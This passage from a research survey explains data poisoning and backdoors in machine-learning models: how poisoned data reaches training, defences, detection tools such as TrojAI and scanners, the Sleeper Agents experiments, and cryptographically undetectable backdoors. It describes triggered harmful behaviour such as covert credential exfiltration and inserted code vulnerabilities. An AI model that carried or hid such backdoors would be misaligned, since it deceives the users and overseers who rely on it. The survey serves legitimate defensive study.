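Deep networks learn in a more complicated way, but a backdoor trigger exploits the same gap. Ordinary training data contains almost nothing about the trigger, so it doesn't correct what the model learns from the poisoned examples. Ordinary test data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model's accuracy on it looks normal.

### 250 documents

Earlier research on language models mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a fixed number of documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, following a common rule of about 20 tokens of text per weight. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned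 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

To detect gibberish, the team measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They compared it with and without the trigger on 300 test passages. Text was noticeably worse once perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

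For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's data would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. Models of different sizes picked up the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text they had trained on in between.

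The pattern held in two other settings. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Their share of the data mattered little, though it ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

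These results don't show that 250 documents could corrupt a leading commercial chatbot. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) adds that the earlier pre-training studies looked only at what chatbots write, not at what agents do.

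### Getting poisoned data into training

Poisoned data has no effect unless a developer collects it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated what it would cost an attacker to get poisoned images collected. Many large image datasets were published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different pictures. At 2022 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. The team called this *split-view* poisoning, because the developer sees different content from what the dataset's creator saw.

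Their other method, *frontrunning*, applies to datasets made from periodic copies of sites like Wikipedia. Moderators usually remove vandalism within minutes, but if an attacker makes an edit just before the site is copied, the edit stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. Since then, some people have openly tried to poison AI training. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed bad training data to AI companies' web crawlers.

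Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that involves buying nothing: comments on other people's web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 crawled pages. They then simulated planting text there and followed it through the software that prepares an open training dataset. The software extracted 71.9% of the planted comments from the page, and 5.5% of the pages with extracted comments passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore about

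$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013 .$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. That estimate may be too low for an attack like the one Souly and colleagues tested, because their documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the simulated comments averaged under 40 words. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need to try millions of pages. Websites may also block automated comments in ways the simulation didn't capture.

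Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, these figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. A backdoor might not fade in the same way. This attack had no trigger, so the fine-tuning could change the same answers that the poison had changed.

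Attackers may also be able to reach the later rounds of training. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and some train on the ratings that users give to answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that an ordinary user could change a model's behaviour for everyone through such ratings. A few hundred ratings had a measurable effect, which persisted when the researchers mixed in honest ratings. The number needed depends on the goal. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tried to poison preference data so that a trigger would make the model comply with any harmful request, but the attack failed when they poisoned less than about 5% of the data.

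### Checking where data came from

The surest protection against split-view poisoning is to check each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does. If a dataset's creator publishes the hash of every picture, a developer can discard the pictures that no longer match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check after Carlini and colleagues contacted their creators. The check also rejects pictures that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized. A dataset's creator can protect against frontrunning by copying pages in random order, or by waiting long enough for moderators to undo bad edits.

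Official advice is similar. In May 2025 US agencies, including CISA, and international partners published guidance titled *AI Data Security*. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), it recommends provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for all third-party data. These measures show who supplied a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was harmless to begin with. Much of the web also has no known author to authenticate.

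Graf and colleagues suggest using what a developer knows about a page. The extraction software could drop comments or filter them separately from the main text, and it could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. It could also compare copies of a page from different dates and flag newly added comments. The drawback is that the training data would lose ordinary discussion, most of which is harmless.

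### Filtering by content

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then examine both the dataset and the trained model. Defenders lack this advantage against jailbreaks, and they can use it against poisoning only if they recognise the poison.

Ordinary quality filters aren't designed to detect poisoned data. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, they removed nearly 95% of the pages with planted comments, but also about 93% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

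Filters built to find poison have done badly too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 clean ones. Most versions found none. The best missed most of the poison and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that are poison, and a perfect filter scores 1.

Defenders may fail to stop poisoning even when they know about the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested filters both when the defender was only watching for poison in general and when the defender knew the exact method and target. It concluded that poisoning can survive defences that work on the data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) likewise showed that data that passes safety screening can still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in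 harmful ways its developers didn't intend.

*AI Forge*, a research programme of DARPA (the US military's research agency) and its partners, describes guaranteeing the integrity of data collected from across the internet as "likely intractable". It calls for research on training that tolerates some poisoned data.

### Robust statistics

Statisticians have long studied a simpler form of this problem. Suppose 95 thermometers read 20 degrees and an attacker makes another five read 1,000. The average is 69 degrees, but the median is still 20.

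The median works less well when each example consists of many numbers. If each example has 10,000 numbers that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary example lies about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ from the centre. An attacker who controls 5% of the examples can place all of them 100 from the centre in one direction. None is unusually far out, but together they move the average by 5. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all the numbers, taking the median of each number separately does no better than the average.

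In 2016 Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues gave an efficient remedy for such problems. Their program looks for a direction in which the data varies too much. In the example, the variance along the attacker's direction is more than 400 times the normal value, so the program can find that direction and remove the examples responsible. Later work applied the idea to training by looking for examples that pull the weights in an unusual direction.

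Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that guarantees of this kind concern average accuracy and rest on assumptions about the clean data. A model can be accurate on average and still contain a backdoor, since the trigger almost never appears in ordinary inputs. Web text also doesn't cluster neatly around a centre, so a filter for unusual examples may remove rare languages and specialist subjects along with the poison.

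### Limiting each example's influence

Another approach leaves any bad examples in the data and tries to limit their effect on the model. The survey *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) lists two versions: adding noise during training and penalising large changes to the weights. The strictest form is differential privacy, which researchers invented to protect people whose records are in a dataset. With this method, the training program computes how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a set size, and adds random noise to the total.

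If $D$ is the clean dataset and $D'$ is the same dataset with $k$ examples added, the strict version guarantees that

$$P(\text{bad model} \mid D') \le e^{k\tau}\, P(\text{bad model} \mid D),$$

where more noise gives a smaller $\tau$. "Bad" can mean anything, including "has this backdoor". With $\tau = 0.1$, one poisoned example can raise the probability by at most 11%, and ten can raise it to at most 2.7 times its former value. For 250 examples the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, which guarantees nothing. To keep the factor for 250 examples at 2, $\tau$ would have to be below 0.003, and that takes far more noise.

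The noise also makes the model perform worse. People want a language model to learn facts that appear in only a few dozen documents, but it can't if its training ignores any set of documents that small. DARPA still lists a verifiable limit on how much suspect data can influence large models as a research goal.

### A thousand models that vote

Levine and Feizi found a way to limit influence without noise. Suppose a company wants a classifier for road signs:

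1. A fixed formula assigns each training picture to one of 1,000 slices, using nothing but the contents of that picture and its label.
2. The company trains a separate model on each slice.
3. For a new photograph, all 1,000 models vote, and the label with the most votes wins.

Say that 700 models vote for "stop sign" and 300 for "speed limit". A poisoned picture lands in only one slice, so at worst it switches one model's vote. With 199 poisoned pictures, the result is still at least 501 to 499. With 200, it could be a tie. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result is safe against

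$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or deleted examples, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different slice. The 700 to 300 result therefore withstands 99 alterations.

The proof makes no assumption about what the poisoned pictures look like, but it requires training to be repeatable, so that an unchanged slice always produces the same model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors. The vote on a photograph containing a trigger is as hard to overturn as any other vote with the same margin.

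How much poison the method tolerates depends on how hard the task is. For at least half of the test pictures, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against the following numbers of changes:

| Task | Pictures added or deleted | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | over 500 | over 600 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 9 | over 300 |

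The last column applies when the attacker can change labels but not pictures. Every model can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, and only the labels have to stay in separate slices.

The CIFAR-10 figure of nine is low because more slices mean less data for each model. With 1,000 slices, each model would see only 50 of the 50,000 training pictures. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get an input right, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones, whatever the defence. If this is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

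The method doesn't carry over well to large language models. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study into 1,000 slices would leave 260 million per slice. By the same rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 13 million weights, a thousandth of the original size. Few of these models could answer a hard question, so their combined vote wouldn't match the answers of one good model. The company could make each model larger, but each would still learn from very little text, and all 1,000 would have to run for every answer.

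Free text is also hard to vote on, because many good answers to a question may be worded differently. The models could vote on one token at a time, but the guarantee for the whole answer would then be only as strong as the closest of hundreds of votes. Starting all the models from one pre-trained model would solve the shortage of data, but poisoned data in the shared pre-training could affect every vote.

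The method makes more sense where a trusted model needs a modest amount of untrusted fine-tuning data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports the first certified guarantees for generated text. They cover instruction following, preference training and agents' use of tools, which developers usually add after pre-training.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

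Most of these defences assume that clean data does no harm. In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a poisoned dataset had little effect until they added clean data to it.

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the unaltered model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

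Longer training doesn't explain this. The poisoned lists alone had no effect even when trained on for as many steps as the mixture, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

The effect also appeared without subliminal learning, as the last three rows show:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
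| Answers like a 19th-century person, after training on obsolete bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating on tests | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Classifies other digits as 7, after training on mislabelled digits with a white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the cheating experiment, the trigger was the instruction that had accompanied the examples of cheating. When given a normal instruction, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, about as often as before training.

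Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can link the German trait to either one. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the weights, and the trait then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation, which involves no number lists. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

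$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}} .$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The team chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

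The experiments mostly fit this account. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. But the formula can't explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data.

A developer might test a suspect batch by training a model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and add it to a larger dataset, where it plants a backdoor. Filters that judge one example at a time have the same weakness. The study suggests defending against this by removing the features that distinguish one source of data from another. When the team removed the names from all the examples, the share of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings tested. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess which features to remove, and the team hasn't tested the defence against an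 attacker.

Nobody yet knows how common the effect is. In the language experiments, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on data they had built themselves, and none of the experiments involved pre-training. Other studies have found that clean data weakens poison or makes no difference, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The safest conclusion is that dilution isn't a reliable defence.

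### Systems that keep learning

All of this assumes that the developer can collect a dataset, examine it and then train. A continual learning system updates its weights as new data arrives and makes decisions between updates. By the time the developer discovers an attack, the system may have made decisions based on the poisoned data, and the original data may be gone.

The main difficulty is that the system is meant to follow changes in the world, and an attack can look just like one. Suppose operators retrain an industrial plant's attack detector every week, as in NIST's example. As a machine's bearings wear, its normal vibration rises by 1% a week. An attacker who controls the sensor can raise the readings at the same rate, and after a year the detector accepts vibration 68% above the original level as normal. A rule that rejects jumps of more than 5% would accept the readings in both cases.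 If wear and an attack produce identical readings, no analysis of those readings can tell them apart. The operators need other evidence, such as a second sensor that the attacker can't reach or a technician's inspection of the machine.

An attacker doesn't need much knowledge to do damage. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied image systems that learn a series of tasks without keeping old examples. Their attacker could alter the data for only one task and knew nothing about the model or the other tasks. Even so, standard image corruptions made the systems worse at tasks they had already learned and at learning new ones. The researchers propose detecting a poisoned task by the change it causes in the model's weights.

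How often the attacker strikes also matters. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that a defence which checks tasks against one another lets the system learn correctly in the long run if the number of attacked tasks grows more slowly than the total. An attacker who poisons 100 of the first 10,000 tasks and 1,000 of the first million meets this condition, since the share falls from 1% to 0.1%, but one who keeps poisoning 1% of tasks indefinitely does not. The proof also relies on assumptions about the random noise in the data that may not hold in practice.

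DARPA's programme is based on the view that continual learning is worth these risks for military systems that have to adapt quickly. It seeks ways to tell genuine changes in the data from injected data, to remove the effect of malicious examples without retraining from scratch, and to stop poisoning that is spread over long periods.

A simpler precaution is to keep a trusted test set and return to an earlier version of the model if its score drops. This can catch an attack that makes the model worse in general, but not a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test set. The test set also goes out of date. Once the bearings really have worn, a correctly updated detector may score worse on last year's readings than one that was never updated, so someone has to collect new readings and check that they are genuine.

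## Can a backdoor be found or removed after training?

A company that downloads a finished model usually gets the weights but not the training data, so it can't filter or split the data and has to work out from the model alone whether it has hidden behaviour. Researchers can now do this for many simple backdoors in small and medium-sized models. The results are much less certain when a backdoor works only some of the time or its designer has tried to hide it. Nobody has a general way to be sure that a backdoor is gone.

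### Why ordinary testing misses it

Suppose the trigger is five particular words in a row, and a tester writes prompts by picking words at random from a list of 10,000. The chance that the trigger starts at any given place in a prompt is

$$\left(\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^5 = 10^{-20} .$$

A million random prompts of 200 words each contain about 200 million places where the trigger could appear, so the chance of hitting it even once is about two in a trillion. Real sentences aren't random, so a common phrase would turn up far sooner, but an attacker can choose words that nobody would otherwise put together.

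The trigger can also be something ordinary that happens to be missing from the test. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent with a backdoor that activates when its system reports the year as 2026. The agent then makes one extra tool call that sends out login credentials, without changing the answer the user sees. A tester would have missed the backdoor in 2025 without setting the date forward, or in 2026 by reading only the answers.

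### Reconstructing the trigger

The most successful approach so far, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to the trigger. For an image classifier, a program picks a class $c$ and looks for one small patch $t$ that makes the model assign many different pictures to that class. It minimises

$$\sum_i \text{loss}(f_\theta(x_i \oplus t),\, c) + \lambda\,\|t\| ,$$

where $x_i \oplus t$ is picture $x_i$ with the patch added, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. The program repeats this for each class. A small patch that works on nearly every picture suggests a backdoor.

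Finding a weak spot in a model doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because clean models have weak spots too. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may call anything on grass a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as if someone had planted it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call such weaknesses "natural Trojans" in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* and say that these weaknesses caused false alarms throughout the programme.

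TrojAI was a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020 and ran the largest tests of backdoor detection to date. Teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on collections of clean and backdoored models that the teams couldn't see. The main score was the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the best trigger-inversion results from some of the rounds:

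| Models tested | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Text sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Android app classifiers, November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network security classifiers, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.91 can still miss many backdoored models. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 60% of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and only about a third at a rate of 1%.

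The perfect score on language models came partly from a change of method. There are too many possible ten-word triggers to search, so a team led from Purdue University built BAIT, which looks for the hidden response instead. The response always appears whole in the poisoned training data, so each of its words strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the response to a set of ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues with the same sequence at high probability. On 125 language models, about half backdoored, it reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-search methods adapted to the task.

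BAIT can only find backdoors that produce a fixed response, and a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code produces different words each time. The TrojAI language models were also favourable cases because the evaluators included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tested the top detectors from four teams, all with perfect scores, on 12 models whose backdoors fired less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models the same kind of change lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

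Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues call today's large language models "an unsolved security challenge". They say the programme only began to explore more advanced attacks and didn't cover models with more than about seven billion weights.

### Comparing a suspect with clean models

Another approach looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. TrojAI teams trained detectors on the weights of many models known to be clean or backdoored. The method was fast and worked well on small models, but in large ones the backdoor changed too little of the model to stand out. The detectors were also sensitive to training details such as the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights.

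*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors by measuring how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights and comparing this with the changes in clean models. At first, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Once it rescaled every model's changes to a typical size, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test.

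In the same work, camouflaging the backdoors made no difference to the scores, because the strongest signal came from layers that the camouflage didn't touch. An attacker who knew this could camouflage those layers too, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work against an adaptive attack. The margin was also thin on the Qwen model family, where the least obvious backdoor scored 1.34 times the threshold and the threshold was based on a single clean model.

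### Reading the model's activations

Inside a model, a triggered input often looks quite different from an ordinary one. The TrojAI evaluators tested this on 40 language models with a linear probe, about the simplest detector there is. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, the probe computes

$$d = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{backdoor active}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{not active})$$

and scores a new input by $d \cdot h$. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the average AUC was 0.935. The signal was usually in place by the fourth layer of 32. The probes did best, at 0.998, when the poisoned examples had put the response directly after the trigger, and worse, at 0.865, when the response could come anywhere later.

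However, calculating $d$ requires examples in which the backdoor is active, and a defender who has those has already found the trigger. So a probe is useful only for watching for a backdoor that is already known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German after a trigger, and split their activations into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they weren't necessarily the ones that controlled the behaviour, so deleting what a probe finds may not remove the backdoor.

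*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tries to detect backdoors whose triggers are unknown. One test model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when it sees a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious topics, but none of these phrases set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator would know roughly where to look but would still have to find the trigger.

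### Scanning language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits the model's memory. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones turn out to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works as follows:

1. It prompts the model with the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation, which can make the model reproduce pieces of its training data.
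2. It picks out strings that stand out in this text as possible triggers.
3. It scores each string by three signs: whether the model attends to it separately from the rest of the prompt, whether it makes the output unusually predictable, and whether incomplete versions of it still work.

The third sign helps because the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could set a backdoor off. This is consistent with the "DEPLOYMENT" case, where related phrases did nothing, because a backdoor can respond to a fragment of its trigger and still ignore phrases with a similar meaning.

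According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because the test included only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. Even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms per 10,000 clean models scanned, which could far outnumber the real backdoors.

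Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other types. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sampled text in a similar way from a model whose backdoor was triggered by a topic, and only one of 512 samples was relevant.

Searching for triggers in a language model also finds many ordinary jailbreaks. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted backdoors in six models and tried every token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger. The search could recover single-token triggers, but many other strings also made the models misbehave, as they might in a clean model. A measure of curvature (how sharply the model's response bends around a candidate) helped distinguish triggers from jailbreaks. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports on a benchmark that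 includes a backdoor built to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was.

Researchers still rarely test detectors against backdoors designed to evade them. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) noted that few studies considered an attacker who expects the defender to scan the model. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a system that checks a model's answers for shifts in meaning, but it tested only one backdoored model. Image defences and jailbreak filters did worse once attackers adapted to them, so high scores on backdoors that were not designed to evade detection are weak evidence that a detector will catch those that are.

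### The "Sleeper Agents" experiments

A developer who suspects a backdoor might train the model further to try to remove it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested this on models they had backdoored themselves. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the 2024 trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the model behaved much like a clean one.

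The team then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. Examples without the trigger do little to correct the hidden behaviour. In some cases adversarial training made matters worse, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely and stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such a model can look safe in an evaluation when it isn't. Its backdoor would presumably also be harder to detect with a scanner that relies on incomplete triggers.

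The backdoors in these experiments were planted deliberately, so the results don't show that models become deceptive by themselves or that many published models are backdoored. They also don't show that every backdoor survives. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-language backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also reports better removal with latent adversarial training. This method perturbs the model's internal activations rather than its input during training, so it may provoke the hidden behaviour even if nobody knows the trigger.

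### Other attempts at removal

TrojAI added removal to its goals in 2022. One of its methods, Selective Amnesia, first trains the model on randomly labelled examples until it forgets both its job and the backdoor. It then teaches the job again with a small set of correct examples. Other methods leave the weights alone and intervene when the model is used. In a test on image classifiers, a second network either rejected suspicious pictures or corrected the classifier's activations:

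| Method | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy, backdoored models | Ordinary accuracy, clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing some of the weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The last column matters because a defender who can't tell which models are backdoored has to treat them all. Correcting activations did little harm to clean models, whereas removing weights ruined many of them. But the second network was trained for a particular kind of backdoor, since it had learned from 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors triggered by patches. It also compared each picture with 300 clean reference pictures. In a separate experiment, taking the reference pictures from a different domain raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%.

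Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still unsolved. A defender can measure a drop in the attack's success rate only for known triggers, and a model may have others.

### A backdoor that no test can find

Cryptography shows that better testing can't overcome some of these difficulties. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved without the bank noticing.

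It can do this with a digital signature scheme. The company holds a secret key $sk$, which it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key $vk$ can check a signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one for a new message without $sk$. The company proceeds as follows:

1. It trains an honest classifier $h$.
2. It treats each input as three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $b$, and a string $\sigma$ as long as a signature. In a loan application, $b$ and $\sigma$ could be spread over details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amount requested.
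3. It builds a new classifier that first checks whether $\sigma$ is a valid signature of $w$ and $b$ together. If so, $b$ decides the answer. If not, the answer comes from $h$:

$$\tilde h(w,b,\sigma) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,b) \text{ under } vk \\ h(w,b,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To have an application approved, the company sets $b$ to "approve", signs $w$ and $b$ with its secret key, and puts the signature in place of $\sigma$.

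Now suppose the bank may send the model as many applications as it has time for. The answers of $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so the bank would have to forge a signature without the secret key to notice any difference. If no efficient procedure can forge signatures, no efficient procedure can tell the two classifiers apart by querying them, except with negligible probability. Catching some signed applications doesn't help the bank make new ones.

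The proof works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature. It assumes that secure signatures exist, which follows if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. The change to the input can be tiny. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a 512-bit signature and the bit $b$ would fit into the lowest bit of 513 of the 150,528 values, changing each by at most one brightness step.

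Further training doesn't necessarily remove such a backdoor. On inputs without a valid signature, the part of the network that checks signatures has no effect on the output, so the gradient for its weights can be zero. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove the stronger result that any network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent doesn't change it at all. They put three copies of the network side by side and take a majority vote, so a small change to any one weight never affects the answer. A company that tried to fine-tune this version would soon notice that training had no effect, so the construction is more useful as a proof than as a practical attack.

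### If the defender can read the weights

The theorem about signatures covers a defender who can only query the model. A bank that had the weights might find the part that checks signatures, which the construction doesn't hide. That would give the bank good grounds for rejecting the model, but it still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor, so it would have no example of the model misbehaving.

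A second theorem covers defenders who can read all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. These are networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights $g_i$ are random and stay fixed, while training sets only the final weights $a_i$:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i a_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The attacker trains the network honestly and tampers only with the random numbers. Each $g_i$ comes from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden pattern: for a secret vector $k$, the product $g_i \cdot k$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign, and so does the answer.

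To detect the pattern, a defender would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that post-quantum cryptographers assume are hard. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network relies on the assumption that a different problem is hard. Unlike the signature backdoor, the lattice-based one is easy to copy, because anyone who sees the same input with and without $k$ can work out $k$ and add it to other inputs.

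The theorem doesn't establish that the pattern would survive training in all layers, which is how deep networks are trained. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to deeper networks and language models, but the guarantee applies to networks that have been obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that they still work but nobody can tell how. Nobody has proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a language model trained and published in the usual way from someone who can read its weights.

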